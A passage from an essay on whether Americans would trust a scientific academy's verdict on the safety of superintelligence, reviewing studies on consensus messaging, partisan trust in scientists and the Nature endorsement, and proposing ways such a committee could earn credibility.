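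Trust in an official body can also change with the people who run it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of Americans confident that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention provide trustworthy health information fell from 72% in September 2024 to 61% in August 2026. Annenberg attributed the 2025 part of the decline mainly to falling confidence among Democrats, whose party had lost control of the agencies. In February 2026, 67% of Americans had confidence in the health agencies' career scientists and 43% in their leaders. An academy should therefore have its committee announce a safety verdict without a cabinet secretary taking part.

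### Whether an agreed finding changes minds

Researchers have often tested how telling people that scientists agree affects them. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) did so with 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and a control group did not. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The last column converts them into the share of the control group that a typical reader of the message would exceed, where 50% means no effect.

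| Outcome | Effect | Share of control group exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| belief in climate change and its human cause | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| worry about climate change | 0.05, possibly zero | 52% |
| support for public action | no direct effect | about 50% |

The message corrected estimates more among right-leaning people and those with little trust in climate scientists, whose estimates started further off. This is encouraging for an academy that wants to reach both parties. But the participants were volunteers recruited online, two-thirds of whom had degrees, and the experiment did not test whether the effects lasted.

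Supporters of such messages argue that correcting people's estimates of scientific agreement leads them to change other opinions. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that the message increases support for climate action through a series of smaller changes in belief and worry. Landrum and Slater describe objections to the model's statistics and failures to replicate its results. On vaccination, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that a message raised people's estimates of agreement by about ten points, but finds no evidence that this increased their support for vaccines. Both sides can accept that people learn what scientists think much more readily than they change their own views.

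Evidence is mixed on whether the Academies' own reports persuade the public. In surveys taken just before and just after the release of the 2016 crops report, the number of people who thought engineered crops were risky fell slightly, mostly among those who distrusted scientists. But few people answered the surveys, and something else that week could have caused the change. In a later online experiment, nearly everyone who read a short summary of the report's safety finding understood it, but they were no less worried about engineered food than people who had read about the history of baseball.

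### What disclosing disagreement costs

Publishing dissents will make an academy's verdict look less certain. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people's average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 79% to 92% among those who read that most scientists agreed, and fell from 79% to 67% among those who read that agreement was relatively low.

Scientists who admit uncertainty do not necessarily lose credibility. A review of 43 articles found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased scientists' credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations. Reporting disagreement among scientists had no significant effect on their credibility, though it made people's attitudes to the science slightly less favourable, by 0.12 standard deviations. That drop is acceptable for a safety verdict, because the public should become less confident that a system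 is safe if a third of the experts think it is dangerous.

### What *Nature* lost by endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half of them, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

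Reading about the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and unbiased (by 0.63). When the survey offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

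The experiment measured reactions within minutes, so some of the lost trust may have returned later. A safety verdict also differs from endorsing a politician. Zhang cites an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. An academy could probably recommend keeping a ban without a comparable backlash, but its president should not campaign for politicians who support it.

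### Whether AI risk has become partisan

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that AI had divided Americans by ideology far less than climate change had. The study compared opinions about three groups of scientists. Respondents answered 13 questions about each group, on matters such as honesty, bias and benefit to the public, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

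| Scientists | Year | Liberal score minus conservative score |
|---|---|---|
| climate scientists | 2023 | 1.32 |
| scientists in general | 2025 | 0.85 |
| AI scientists | 2024 | 0.48 |
| AI scientists | 2025 | 0.28 |

The gap was small partly because liberals had a low opinion of AI scientists too. On trustworthiness alone, AI scientists scored 2.97, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Respondents were most critical of AI science for causing unintended consequences. People of all political views would therefore be less inclined to trust a committee made up mostly of AI researchers, which is another reason to include statisticians, safety engineers and other outsiders.

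These surveys ended in February 2025, before the *Statement on Superintelligence* and the American bill to ban the technology. The Statement's first signatories came from both right and left, but the bill's sponsors, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, are both on the left. If voters come to see the ban mainly as Sanders's idea, Republicans may turn against it and against any academy that concludes that the danger is real.

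Party leaders can also move their supporters the other way. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched Trump endorse the COVID-19 vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer yes rather than no when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. A Republican president who accepted an unfavourable safety verdict might do more to persuade Republicans than the academy could.

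### Who would reject "safe" and who would reject "not safe"

Nobody appears to have tested how Americans would react to either verdict, so this is a guess from the surveys. People in both parties who distrust AI companies and suspect that bad results stay hidden would probably doubt a verdict of "safe". More Republicans than Democrats would probably doubt a verdict of "not safe", because Republicans have less confidence in scientists. They are also much less likely than Democrats to want scientists to take an active part in policy, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024). People in either party who expect superintelligence to make them rich or cure their illnesses would also doubt a verdict of "not safe".

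People can reject a verdict even if they trusted the academy beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman is 90% sure superintelligence would be dangerous and thinks the academy is right 80% of the time. If it announces "safe", she should still be about 69% sure of the danger, so she should think there is only about a 31% chance that the academy got this question right. A man who trusts the academy equally but is 90% sure superintelligence would be safe should react in the same way to "not safe".

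If an academy ruled superintelligence safe and the public did not believe it, the Statement's second condition, strong public support, would probably fail and the ban would stay. But legislators could respond to public disbelief in a "not safe" ruling by repealing the ban while the danger remained. An academy should therefore take particular care to explain that ruling to the people most likely to reject it.

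### What an academy could do beforehand

An academy is trustworthy if its procedure tends to produce right answers, whether or not the public trusts it. The committee on engineered crops held three public meetings, and one member, Peter Kareiva, praised "a process that really listened to the public" in the Genetic Literacy Project's *National Academies committee members reflect on GMO report* (2016). KQED noted that a campaign group attacked the committee's ties to industry before the report came out. By contrast, the geneticists who advised on radiation in 1956 seem to have hidden their disagreements so that people would believe them. A government should judge an academy by its procedure and record, because an academy the public trusts could still be wrong about superintelligence.

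Some steps that might earn trust have better evidence behind them than others.

| Step | Evidence that it affects trust |
|---|---|
| staying out of elections | a large experiment found that an endorsement did serious damage |
| admitting uncertainty | many experiments, with a very small gain in credibility |
| disclosing who paid | 84% of Americans call this important for scientists, which does not show that it would increase their trust |
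| publishing the criteria in advance | indirect |
| appointing sceptics of both kinds | indirect |
| holding open hearings | weak, since the crops committee held them and critics still distrusted it |

Publishing the criteria is worth doing even though the evidence for it is thin. When the National Academies announced their 2025 climate review, they promised to report the supporting evidence, level of confidence and any areas of disagreement for each conclusion (Lowry (2025), in *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence*). A committee on superintelligence should go further and state which results would lead it to say "safe". This might help because a verdict may damage trust more when it is a surprise. In the *Nature* experiment, Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who already took it for granted.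 People who know the criteria should be less surprised by the verdict, though they may still dislike it.

The committee should also include someone who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. If both signed the ruling, each could defend it to people who would not listen to the other. This might fail if people on either side decided that the member who shared their view had betrayed them.

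An academy could test much of this before announcing a verdict. It could show random samples of both parties different versions of an invented report, with and without a dissent or a list of criteria, and measure who believed each one. The National Academies could afford to survey about 1,570 people for each version, which would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.
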